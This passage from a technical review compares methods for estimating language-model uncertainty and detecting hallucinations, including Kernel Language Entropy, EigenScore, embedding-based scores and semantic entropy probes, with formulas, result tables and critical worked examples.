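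Lin and colleagues tested these scores on TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with 20 answers per question. GPT-3.5 marked the answers, and a human check put its accuracy at about 95%. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). It is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the most doubtful have been thrown out, averaged over every possible rejection rate. A random score gets the model's ordinary accuracy. These are the results in percent for the eigenvalue score:

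| Model and question set | Random | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 61.2 | 79.2 | 85.0 |
| LLaMA 2, TriviaQA | 76.2 | 94.0 | 93.1 |
| LLaMA 2, CoQA | 78.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| LLaMA 2, Natural Questions | 44.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 |

The large gain is for the older LLaMA, and with LLaMA 2 the two methods perform about equally well. The baseline may also have been weak, because the paper first appeared before the 2024 correction to the semantic entropy formula. The three graph scores also performed similarly, which is expected for the first two because they have so much in common. The choice of similarity measure affected the results more than the choice of formula.

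### Kernel Language Entropy

The graph scores aren't entropies. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, define an entropy directly on a table of similarities. They require the table $K$ to be symmetric, to have no negative eigenvalues and to have a trace of 1, which means that its diagonal entries add up to 1. The eigenvalues are then non-negative and also add up to 1, just as probabilities do. Putting them into the usual entropy formula gives the *von Neumann entropy*, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states:

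$$\mathrm{KLE}=-\operatorname{Tr}(K\log K)=-\sum_k \lambda_k\log\lambda_k$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the scaled table is

$$K=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\ s&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. At $s=0.8$ they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is the same as for two clusters with those probabilities. The table compares this entropy with two of the graph scores.

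| Similarity $s$ | Degree score | Eigenvalue score | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.562 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three scores fall as the answers become more alike, so they would rank any collection of two-answer sets identically. With more answers, their rankings can differ. Suppose one set of four answers consists of two perfectly matching pairs with nothing in common between them, and in another set of four, every pair of answers has similarity 1/3. Both sets have a degree score of 0.5 and an eigenvalue score of 2. Only the von Neumann entropy distinguishes them, at 0.69 for the first set and 1.24 for the second.

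Nikitin and colleagues compute $K$ from a weighted graph of the answers rather than using NLI outputs directly. They score each verdict as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the scores for the two directions to get an edge weight between 0 and 2. They then compute a *heat kernel*, $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is the simpler Laplacian $D-W$ and $t$ is a setting. The kernel describes how a unit of heat placed on one answer flows along the edges for a time $t$. The similarity of two answers depends on how much heat gets from one to the other. If $t$ is too large, the heat spreads evenly over any connected graph and the entropy falls to almost zero. Heat can also travel through third answers, so two contradictory answers get a positive similarity if both are linked to a vaguer one.

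Nikitin and colleagues prove that their method generalises semantic entropy. For any clustering, they construct a table with one block per cluster and zeros elsewhere. In the block of a cluster with probability $p$ and $n$ answers, every entry is $p/n$. Each block has $p$ as its only non-zero eigenvalue, so the von Neumann entropy of the table equals the semantic entropy. If nine answers are Paris and one is London, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33.

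The theorem shows that a table with the right entropy exists, but the heat kernel is not that table. For two answers joined by an edge of weight $w$, the heat kernel gives a similarity of $\tanh(tw)$. At $t=0.5$, two answers that entail each other have a similarity of 0.76 and an entropy of 0.37, while semantic entropy gives zero. For ten such answers, the difference is less than 0.01. Even so, only experiments can settle whether the version in use ranks answers better than semantic entropy does, because the theorem doesn't address ranking.

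Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets, which gave 60 combinations of model and question set. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and used Llama 3 8B to grade the main answer. The heat-kernel version won significantly more often than it lost against each earlier method. The AUROC values for the two largest models are below. SVAMP is the set of school arithmetic problems.

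| | BioASQ | Natural Questions | SQuAD | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, heat kernel | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 40B, semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Falcon 40B, heat kernel | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The average gain was 0.09 for Llama 2 and 0.04 for Falcon. On Llama 2 70B, P(True) was within 0.02 of the heat kernel on every dataset except TriviaQA.

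Later comparisons disagree about the gain. McCabe and colleagues found Kernel Language Entropy among the three plausible leaders in their ranking of eleven methods. But in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on question answering, the heat-kernel version did worse than plain discrete semantic entropy. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, tested it with four models on five question sets, and it had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy in 15 of the 20 combinations. Three of the four models had also been in the 2024 study, so the choice of models is unlikely to fully explain the result. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers that were as brief as possible, which may leave few shades of meaning to grade. I would not treat the 2024 gain as established for short answers.

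Most of the computation for all these scores goes into generating the answers and running the NLI model on every pair. Calculating a further score from the same results takes very little more. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) therefore combines semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and Kernel Language Entropy, all computed from the same 20 answers, into a single confidence score.

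### Nearest neighbours instead of averages

Adding up similarities makes a score sensitive to the odd stray answer, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Their alternative borrows from a statistical method that estimates entropy from the distance between each data point and its nearest neighbour. If most points have a close neighbour, the distribution is concentrated. For $n$ answers, with $f(a_i,a_j)$ as the similarity of two of them, the score is

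$$\mathrm{SNNE}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

The exponential magnifies large similarities, so the inner sum depends mostly on the answers closest to $a_i$. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly they dominate. The inner sum also includes the similarity of $a_i$ to itself, which is the highest possible value. If $\tau$ is very small, that term far outweighs the others and the score is nearly the same for every question. The similarity can be word overlap, an NLI score or the cosine between sentence vectors. When token probabilities are available, a weighted version replaces $1/n$ with each answer's share of the total probability.

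Discrete semantic entropy is a special case of this score, too. If $\exp(f/\tau)$ is $1/n$ for two answers in the same cluster and zero otherwise, the inner sum for each answer is the share of answers in its cluster. Averaging the negative logarithm of this share over all ten answers gives the entropy. As with Kernel Language Entropy, this requires an artificial similarity that nobody would choose in practice.

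Nguyen and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1 from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini. On five question-answering sets, both versions of the score had a higher average AUROC than every other method they tried, including semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, the lead over semantic entropy was widest when the answers fell into many clusters, as expected from the argument about distances between clusters. The new score also led when they tested Phi-3-mini on two summarisation and two translation tasks. Average word overlap came second on these tasks among methods that need only text, but it did poorly on question answering.

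### Vague answers and answers that never came up

All of these methods treat similarity as symmetric, so they don't capture that "Greece" is a vaguer version of "Olympia". *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information. It still forms clusters by mutual entailment, but it also records when entailment between two clusters runs only one way. It then uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign probability to a set of possibilities without immediately dividing it among them.

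Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. Five sampled answers form four clusters: George VI, Queen Elizabeth II, "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. Since "queen elizabeth" might mean Elizabeth II or another Elizabeth, the method assigns that answer's probability to both possibilities jointly. It also adds a fifth possibility for any other monarch. The sampled answers' probabilities total less than 1, and the method assigns the remainder to all five possibilities jointly, because an unsampled answer could be a rewording of a sampled one. Finally, the method splits each joint probability equally among its members and computes an ordinary entropy.

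The treatment of the remainder affects the score. In one scenario the sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8, and in another each is half as likely, for a total of 0.4. Semantic entropy rescales both to the same distribution, so it gives 1.55 bits (using base-2 logarithms) each time, which Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues round to 2. Evidential semantic entropy gives 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second.

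The same procedure reduces the problem with the BSkyB launch date, where some answers gave the full date and others only the year. If each has probability 0.5, semantic entropy is 1 bit. The evidential version assigns half of the year's probability to the full date and half to other dates in that year, which lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits. The equal split is a convention, though, and when a model answers "1998" in some runs and gives the full date in others, the year probably refers to that date.

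The method can also raise a score from zero. All five Falcon 40B samples wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of the fictional Sergeant Cuff, and all five correctly gave "albedo" as the astronomical term for reflectivity. Semantic entropy was zero for both questions. For the Cuff question, the unseen answers had a total probability of 0.20 and the evidential score was 0.47 bits. For the albedo question, the probability was 0.10 and the score was 0.28 bits.

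Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models on four question sets, with five brief answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Across the 40 combinations of model and question set, their method did better than semantic entropy significantly more often than it did worse. For Llama-2-7B and Falcon 40B, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.003 to +0.026 and averaged 0.014. For Llama-2-7B, the probability of the unseen answers alone did slightly better than the full method on two of the four sets, so part of the gain may have little to do with vagueness.

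The approach is hard to extend to long answers because any particular paragraph has a tiny probability, so nearly all the probability counts as unseen. Length normalisation would fix the scale, but the probabilities of all possible answers would no longer add up to 1. The method also requires token probabilities, because sample counts give no information about the answers that weren't sampled.

### Sentence embeddings instead of entailment

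Other researchers replace the NLI model with a *sentence encoder*, a separate network trained to turn sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors, called embeddings. The encoder runs once per answer, so ten answers need ten runs instead of up to 90 entailment checks.

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, use the plainest version. Their score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $M$ answers:

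$$\mathrm{SEU}=1-\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

They motivate it with pairs of answers that DeBERTa does not merge. In one pair, the first answer says that mitochondria produce energy for the cells, and the second says that they provide energy to cells in the body. The cosine similarity of this pair is 0.974. Two descriptions of what happens to heated ice score 0.893, and two of what mammals have in common score 0.927. Only one of the mammal answers gives humans and dogs as examples, so under mutual entailment those two arguably should not be merged.

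The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B on three question sets. Each model gave five short answers per question at temperature 0.5, and ROUGE-L was used to mark correctness. The cosine score matched or beat semantic entropy for every combination of model and question set. For Natural Questions, Grewal and colleagues also report what happens if a user accepts only answers that score below a threshold. They chose the threshold for each method to maximise the gap between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted.

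| Model | Right accepted, cosine | Right accepted, semantic entropy | Wrong accepted, cosine | Wrong accepted, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 76% | 67% | 22% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 56% | 33% | 23% |

Any method accepts more right answers, and more wrong ones, at a looser threshold. The extra right answers are therefore not enough to support Grewal and colleagues' claim that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. A fairer comparison is the gap between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted, which is 3 to 7 percentage points wider for the cosine score.

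Embeddings can also replace NLI inside an existing formula. *CSS* (2024) keeps the graph scores of Lin and colleagues but computes the weights with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Raveendran and colleagues return to clustering. They place the question before each answer, encode the result, and group the vectors with K-medoids, which builds each cluster around one actual answer. They choose the number of clusters based on how compact and well separated the clusters are. The score is an ordinary probability-weighted entropy. As they describe it, the procedure accepts a single cluster only if all the vectors are practically identical, so answers that all agree may still be split in two if their wording varies.

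With ten answers per question, this method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in most of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The average gain was only about 0.005, smaller than the margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04 on the individual values. Raveendran and colleagues also gave the method an advantage by tuning two of its thresholds, separately for each model and question set, on answers already marked right or wrong. The result supports their more modest claim that one can remove the NLI model with little loss. On SVAMP, where answers are numbers, the method had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy for three of the four models.

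Unlike entailment checks, embeddings don't label contradictions. Nikitin and colleagues note that their broad sense of similarity includes relatedness between opposites. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, warn that two factually inconsistent statements can have highly similar embeddings.

Suppose an encoder gives "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" a similarity of 0.9, and a model's ten answers are five copies of each sentence. The average cosine score is 0.06, where a lower score means more certainty. Ten paraphrases of a single claim would score 0.07 if their average similarity matched that of Grewal and colleagues' three example pairs. The model that splits its answers between Paris and Rome would therefore be rated slightly more certain than the one that only varies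 its wording.

Li and Du respond by combining the two kinds of similarity. They multiply the entailment scores for the two directions, multiply that product by the embedding similarity, and take the square root. A pair with an embedding similarity of 0.9 and an entailment product of 0.01 gets a weight of only 0.09. The method can therefore separate contradictory answers again, but it also needs the NLI model again, which adds computation and makes mistakes.

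## The view that the model's own hidden states should be compared

In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose measuring agreement directly on the hidden states of the model that produced the answers, without a second model. They argue that NLI models and sentence encoders miss evidence because they use only the finished text. At every step, a model such as LLaMA-7B computes 4,096 numbers per layer but adds only one token to the answer. "1969" is the same text whether the model gave it a probability of 0.95 or 0.4. They also cite earlier experiments in which a classifier could tell true statements from false ones by their hidden states.

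Turning hidden states into text destroys less information than the argument implies. In a model that writes from left to right, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so anyone with the model's weights can recover the original hidden states by running the question and the finished answer through it again. The real difference is that the network that wrote the answers now turns them into vectors, instead of a smaller network trained for another purpose. Only experiments can show whether that is an improvement.

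### EigenScore

The score that Chen and colleagues propose, EigenScore, starts with $K$ sampled answers to one question. They used ten, drawn at temperature 0.5. For each answer, the method takes the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer, which is a vector of $d$ numbers, and subtracts the average of those $d$ numbers from each of them. It then takes the dot product of every pair of vectors, which gives a $K$-by-$K$ table:

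$$\Sigma=Z^{\top}J_dZ,\qquad J_d=I_d-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

The columns of $Z$ are the $K$ vectors, and $J_d$ performs the subtraction. Two vectors that point the same way have a large entry in the table, so it is a table of cosine similarities without the division by length. The method adds $\alpha=0.001$ to each diagonal entry, and the score is the average logarithm of the resulting eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$:

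$$E=\frac1K\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I_K)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

A higher score means more spread. The determinant of $\Sigma$ is the square of the volume of the box that has the vectors as its edges. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles span a square with an area of 1, and the area shrinks to zero as the angle between them closes to zero. The added 0.001 keeps the logarithm from going to minus infinity when the determinant is zero.

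Kernel Language Entropy also uses the eigenvalues of a table of similarities, but it multiplies each logarithm by the eigenvalue itself, so eigenvalues near zero hardly count. EigenScore gives every eigenvalue the same weight, and those near zero have the most extreme logarithms. For two answers whose vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $1+s$ and $1-s$, plus 0.001 each. With base-10 logarithms for EigenScore, the two measures compare as follows:

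| Similarity $s$ | EigenScore | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.562 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.031 |
| 1 | −1.35 | 0 |

At a similarity of 0.8, the von Neumann entropy has lost more than half its value, while EigenScore has covered only a sixth of its range. More than a third of EigenScore's range lies between similarities of 0.99 and 1. EigenScore is therefore far more sensitive to whether two answers are exactly identical than to whether they are broadly similar or unrelated.

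### Two cases worked through

Chen and colleagues print the eigenvalues for a number of questions that LLaMA-7B answered from the Natural Questions set. Base-10 logarithms reproduce their scores.

Asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered "the detroit red wings" ten times out of ten. The largest eigenvalue is 5.235, including the added 0.001, and the other nine are 0.001. The logarithm of 5.235 is 0.72 and that of 0.001 is −3, so the score is

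$$\frac{0.72+9\times(-3)}{10}=-2.63.$$

The answer is wrong, because the Montreal Canadiens hold the record. Its score of −2.63 still indicates a trustworthy answer, since the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in this experiment was −1.74. Another question asked what people called the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor. The model correctly answered "electors" ten times, and the score was also −2.63.

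When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave answers that included the small intestine, the liver and fatty tissues. Seven eigenvalues are above 0.001: 3.716, 0.434, 0.378, 0.175, 0.099, 0.042 and 0.025. Their logarithms sum to −4.95, and the remaining three contribute −9, so the score is −13.95 divided by 10, or −1.40. That is above the threshold, so the score triggered a warning. The warning counted as a success because the model's main answer, "in the small intestine", did not match the reference, "in the duodenum". The duodenum is the first part of the small intestine, so the model's answer was marked wrong even though it was correct but less specific.

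### Distinct strings and distinct meanings

The number of eigenvalues above 0.001 matches the number of differently spelled answers in nearly all the printed cases. These are seven of them:

| The ten sampled answers | Distinct strings | Eigenvalues above 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "the detroit red wings" | 1 | 1 | −2.63 |
| "substitute" or "a substitute" | 2 | 2 | −2.40 |
| England, Britain or Great Britain | 3 | 3 | −2.23 |
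| Five name Welch, four McCarthy and one Stalin | 5 | 5 | −1.85 |
| Nine say 1969 and one says 1965 | 6 | 6 | −1.59 |
| Several parts of the body that might absorb iron | 7 | 7 | −1.40 |
| Various start and end points for a highway | 9 | 9 | −1.05 |

Randomness enters a language model's output only when the software picks a token, so identical answers to the same question have identical hidden states and identical columns in $Z$. If only seven of ten vectors are different, the table built from them has at most seven non-zero eigenvalues, and the other three are exactly zero before the method adds 0.001. The limit is normally reached because, with thousands of dimensions and only ten answers, the vectors for different strings are nearly always linearly independent. Both exceptions in print exceed the limit, and both come from a question about the top wine-producing states. One set of answers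 has a single distinct string but two eigenvalues above 0.001, and the other has five distinct strings and nine such eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues don't explain either, though they may have trimmed the answers for print.

Each new string raises one eigenvalue above its minimum, so the score rises whether or not the string makes a new claim. With ten answers, raising an eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score. This partly brings back the problem semantic entropy was meant to solve, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" again count as different outcomes.

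The score is more than a count, because similar vectors raise an eigenvalue less. One set contains both "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy", and its smallest eigenvalue above the floor is 0.005, presumably because of the missing full stop, which adds only 0.07 to the score. But the score measures differences coarsely. A set in which one answer names Clare Torry as the singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky" and the rest name Freddie Mercury scores −2.38, while the set that varies only between "substitute" and "a substitute" scores −2.40.

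The two middle rows of the table show how poorly hidden-state similarity can track agreement in meaning. When asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, the model gave 1969 nine times, but worded it as "in 1969", "around 1969" and longer sentences. When asked who said "Have you no sense of decency?", its answers were split between Joseph Welch and Joseph McCarthy, with one vote for Stalin. If a perfect judge grouped the answers by year and by name, discrete semantic entropy would be 0.33 for the Mass question and 0.94 for the quotation. EigenScore ranks them the other way round. The paper still counted both results as successes, because 1969 did not match the reference answer, "from 1967 onwards", and the main answer to the other question, Welch, was correct. A score can therefore do well in a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with agreement in meaning.

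### Whether EigenScore is an entropy

Chen and colleagues justify their formula by linking it to differential entropy, the extension of entropy to continuous quantities. For a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the differential entropy is

$$H=\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac d2(\log 2\pi+1).$$

Only the log-determinant depends on the spread, so they conclude that EigenScore represents the entropy of the answers in the space of hidden states.

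This assumes that the answer vectors follow a Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud. Answers that name Welch, McCarthy and Stalin are more likely to form separate clumps, and ten copies of one string occupy a single point, where differential entropy is minus infinity. The Gaussian formula also uses the determinant of the $d$-by-$d$ sample covariance matrix. Ten vectors in 4,096 dimensions can vary in at most nine directions around their average, so this determinant is zero even when all ten answers differ.

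EigenScore's table is also centred differently from a covariance matrix. A covariance matrix measures how answers vary by subtracting the average answer from each one, which leaves only their differences. $J_d$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries, so whatever the answers have in common stays in the table. With the usual centring, ten identical answers would have ten eigenvalues of 0.001 and a score of −3. In the Stanley Cup case, the largest eigenvalue is instead 5.235, which reflects the length of the shared vector and is unrelated to spread. That length varies from answer to answer, so ten copies of "Edward Kenway", the answer to a question about a video game, scored −2.67, while the Stanley Cup answers scored −2.63.

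The practical effect is small because the largest eigenvalue is only one of ten and its logarithm is below 1 in all the printed cases. But the derivation doesn't justify treating EigenScore as an entropy. It is better described as the logarithm of a volume, and evidence that it is useful has to come from experiments.

### The original results

The 2024 experiments covered LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four question sets. A model's main answer counted as right if a sentence encoder gave it a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference. These are the AUROC values for LLaMA-7B:

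| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| String entropy, length-normalised | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Average word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

Perplexity here is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a single answer. It requires no repeated sampling, yet it did best on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of those answers. EigenScore clearly led on the two datasets that include a passage of text with each question, and led by less on Natural Questions.

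EigenScore's lead over word overlap also depends on how strictly the answers are marked. On CoQA, when an answer needed a ROUGE-L score of only 0.3 against the reference to count as correct, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.764 and word overlap had 0.758. At a threshold of 0.7, the figures were 0.835 and 0.793. Answer length may account for part of the lead, but that is a separate dispute.

Their evidence against semantic entropy is weaker. On CoQA, with five answers per question from LLaMA-7B, they report an AUROC of 0.712 for EigenScore and 0.649 for semantic entropy, but they copied the semantic entropy figure from another paper instead of running the method themselves. EigenScore's results also vary between the paper's tables. For OPT-6.7B on CoQA, with ten answers both times, its AUROC is 0.765 in the main results and 0.719 in the comparison with semantic entropy.

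With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, layers near the middle worked best, while early layers and the last ones did significantly worse. The last token's vector from a middle layer also did better than the average of all token vectors in the final layer. Performance improved with more samples up to about fifteen and fell sharply at temperatures above 1. The computation takes about 0.06 seconds per question, which is little compared with the time needed for sampling.

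### Clipping extreme activations

A measure of spread cannot detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Chen and colleagues tried to deal with this by making the model's answers vary more. They noticed that some hidden-state activations in the second-to-last layer are extreme, and suspected that these produce overconfident answers. Their examples support this only weakly. Two questions with consistent answers averaged 15 and 13 extreme activations, and two with scattered answers averaged 2 and 3.

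The remedy keeps the hidden states of 3,000 tokens in memory. It uses them to find cutoffs for the highest and lowest 0.2% of values at each position in the vector, and clips any value beyond a cutoff to that cutoff. The final layer then takes the clipped vector as input, so clipping changes the token probabilities and therefore the answers.

Clipping had little effect on detection. For LLaMA-7B, it raised EigenScore from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA and from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions. Word overlap gained slightly more, rising from 0.748 to 0.766 and from 0.738 to 0.748. In the main results, EigenScore uses clipping and word overlap does not, so about a fifth of EigenScore's 0.056 lead on CoQA comes from clipping. The lead is 0.038 when both methods use it. When the researchers computed the clipping thresholds in advance from a batch of questions, EigenScore's result on Natural Questions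 fell to 0.753, below the 0.759 it reached without clipping.

Three printed examples raise a further doubt about clipping. In the first, the question asked who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*, and the model answered "Edward Kenway" ten times. Clipping changed these answers to a mixture of names and raised the score above the threshold, which the paper counts as catching a hallucination. The reference answer is "third-person perspective", but Edward Kenway is the main character. In the second, clipping made the model less consistent in naming California as a top wine-producing state. The reference answer is Washington, but California is the largest producer in the United States. In the third, about the song on which Clare Torry sang, the answer "Freddie Mercury" is clearly wrong, but clipping raised the score only from −2.63 to −2.38, which still indicates a trustworthy answer.

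### Hidden states combined with entailment clusters

Joo and Cho (2025), in *Cleanse*, use hidden states as a supplement to entailment rather than a replacement. They sort the answers into clusters by mutual entailment and take the same kind of vector as EigenScore, from the last token at the middle layer. Their score is the share of the total similarity that lies within clusters:

$$\text{Cleanse}=\frac{\sum_{\text{pairs in the same cluster}}\cos(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\cos(e_i,e_j)}$$

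A high score means the answers agree. If all the cosines are equal, the score is the fraction of pairs in which both answers belong to the same cluster. In that case, if nine answers are Paris and one is London, 36 of the 45 pairs match and the score is 0.80.

When the cosines are unequal, the score can oddly rise as a conflicting answer's vector gets further from the others. Suppose the Paris answers have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0.9 with the London answer. The score is then 36 divided by 44.1, or 0.82. If the similarity with the London answer falls to 0.5, the score rises to 0.89, and at zero it is 1, the value for perfect agreement. This happens because Joo and Cho treat similarity between clusters as a penalty.

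They tested four models on SQuAD and CoQA and marked answers with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.7. These are some of the AUROC values:

| Method | LLaMA-7B, SQuAD | LLaMA-7B, CoQA | Mistral-7B, SQuAD | Mistral-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word overlap | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.690 | 0.749 |
| Average cosine of hidden states | 0.796 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.741 |
| Cleanse | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.802 |

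For Mistral-7B, the plain average of hidden-state similarities did worse than word overlap on both datasets, so the advantage of hidden states doesn't hold for every model. Adding the clusters raised the AUROC by 0.10 on SQuAD. The clusters may account for most of Cleanse's performance, since Mistral-7B's wrong answers on SQuAD formed about two more clusters than its right ones. Comparing Cleanse with semantic entropy, or with a count of the clusters, would show what the hidden states add. Joo and Cho report neither comparison, nor one with EigenScore.

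### Weighting votes by hidden-state similarity

Similarity between hidden states can also help to choose an answer. The usual approach, majority voting, samples several chains of reasoning and picks the most common conclusion. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, adjust the vote according to how alike the hidden states are among responses that reach the same conclusion. They suspect that an answer is less likely to be right if the model reaches it in very different internal states. Each candidate answer $a$ gets the value

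$$V_a=\lambda\cdot\text{consistency}_a+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{frequency}_a,$$

where consistency is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses that chose $a$, and frequency is their share of the total. The vectors come from the token just before the model states its choice. Suppose seven of twelve responses choose A with an average similarity of 0.70, and five choose B with 0.95. At $\lambda=0.5$, A gets 0.64 and B gets 0.68, so B wins although it has fewer votes.

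The tests used multiple-choice questions, where agreement is a matter of matching letters, and four open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Each question got six or twelve responses, in some cases from several wordings of the instructions. The reported accuracies cover only questions on which the responses disagreed, because elsewhere every voting method gives the same result. Jiang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the layer on half the data and tested on the other half:

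| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, accuracy | 52.9% | 44.7% | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| Gain with entailment scores, points | 1.06 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.55 |
| Gain with hidden states, points | 1.84 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Gain with sparse features, points | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.89 |

The entailment version replaces the cosine similarity with an NLI model's entailment probabilities. The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a hidden state with a small number of active features, here about 100 of more than 10,000 for each response. All the gains are modest, and hidden states beat entailment by less than a point on every model.

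A further test suggests that raw hidden states and sparse features capture different things. Jiang and colleagues took questions on which the responses split almost evenly between two answers, and asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which group reasoned more coherently. The group with the more similar sparse features matched that choice in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and question set. For raw hidden states the range was 45% to 73%, often close to chance. Yet both improved accuracy by about the same amount. Raw hidden-state similarity therefore carries some information about correctness, but it isn't clear that it reflects shared reasoning or meaning. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't guard against consistent errors, because a model that is systematically wrong may well have similar hidden states each time.

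### Predicting the spread from one answer

If a model's hidden states reflect how uncertain it is, repeated sampling may be unnecessary. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier that uses the hidden state of one answer to predict whether the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers would be high or low.

To build the training data, they generate a greedy answer to each question and save its hidden state. They then sample ten more answers at temperature 1, cluster them by mutual entailment, and compute discrete semantic entropy. A threshold $\gamma$ divides the entropies $H_j$ into a low and a high group. It is the value that makes each group as uniform as possible:

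$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_\gamma\left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

$\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the group averages. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.2 and 1.6, the best threshold lies between 0.33 and 1.2. A logistic regression then learns to predict the group from the hidden state. After training, a new question needs one answer instead of ten.

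A semantic entropy probe doesn't need training questions with known answers, unlike the supervised probe in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison. Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy is also easier to extract than truth, because entropy is a property of the model, while truth depends on facts outside it. Across several models and four question sets, their probes carried over to new kinds of questions better than probes trained on correctness. The entropy probes still did worse than methods that draw the samples.

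The hidden state of the question's last token, before the model has written anything, also predicted semantic entropy. This supports the idea that hidden states hold information about uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. But a probe is trained on labels from an entailment judge, so it learns the judge's mistakes too. It also isn't trained to flag errors that the model repeats across samples, because their semantic entropy is low.

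Other researchers use a single answer without training a probe. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) measure how strongly the hidden states of the answer depend on those of the question. They hypothesize that this link weakens when an answer is false. They report an average AUROC about 3% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best repeated-sampling method in a comparison that included EigenScore, with about half the computing time. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) count the directions in which the hidden states of all the tokens in one text vary strongly. Their AUROC values on longer texts are between 0.57 and 0.67, even with the best layer chosen for each model. Neither method compares sampled answers, so neither measures agreement. If Chatterjee and colleagues are right, though, a single answer can provide much of the information that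 EigenScore gets from ten.

### Closed models

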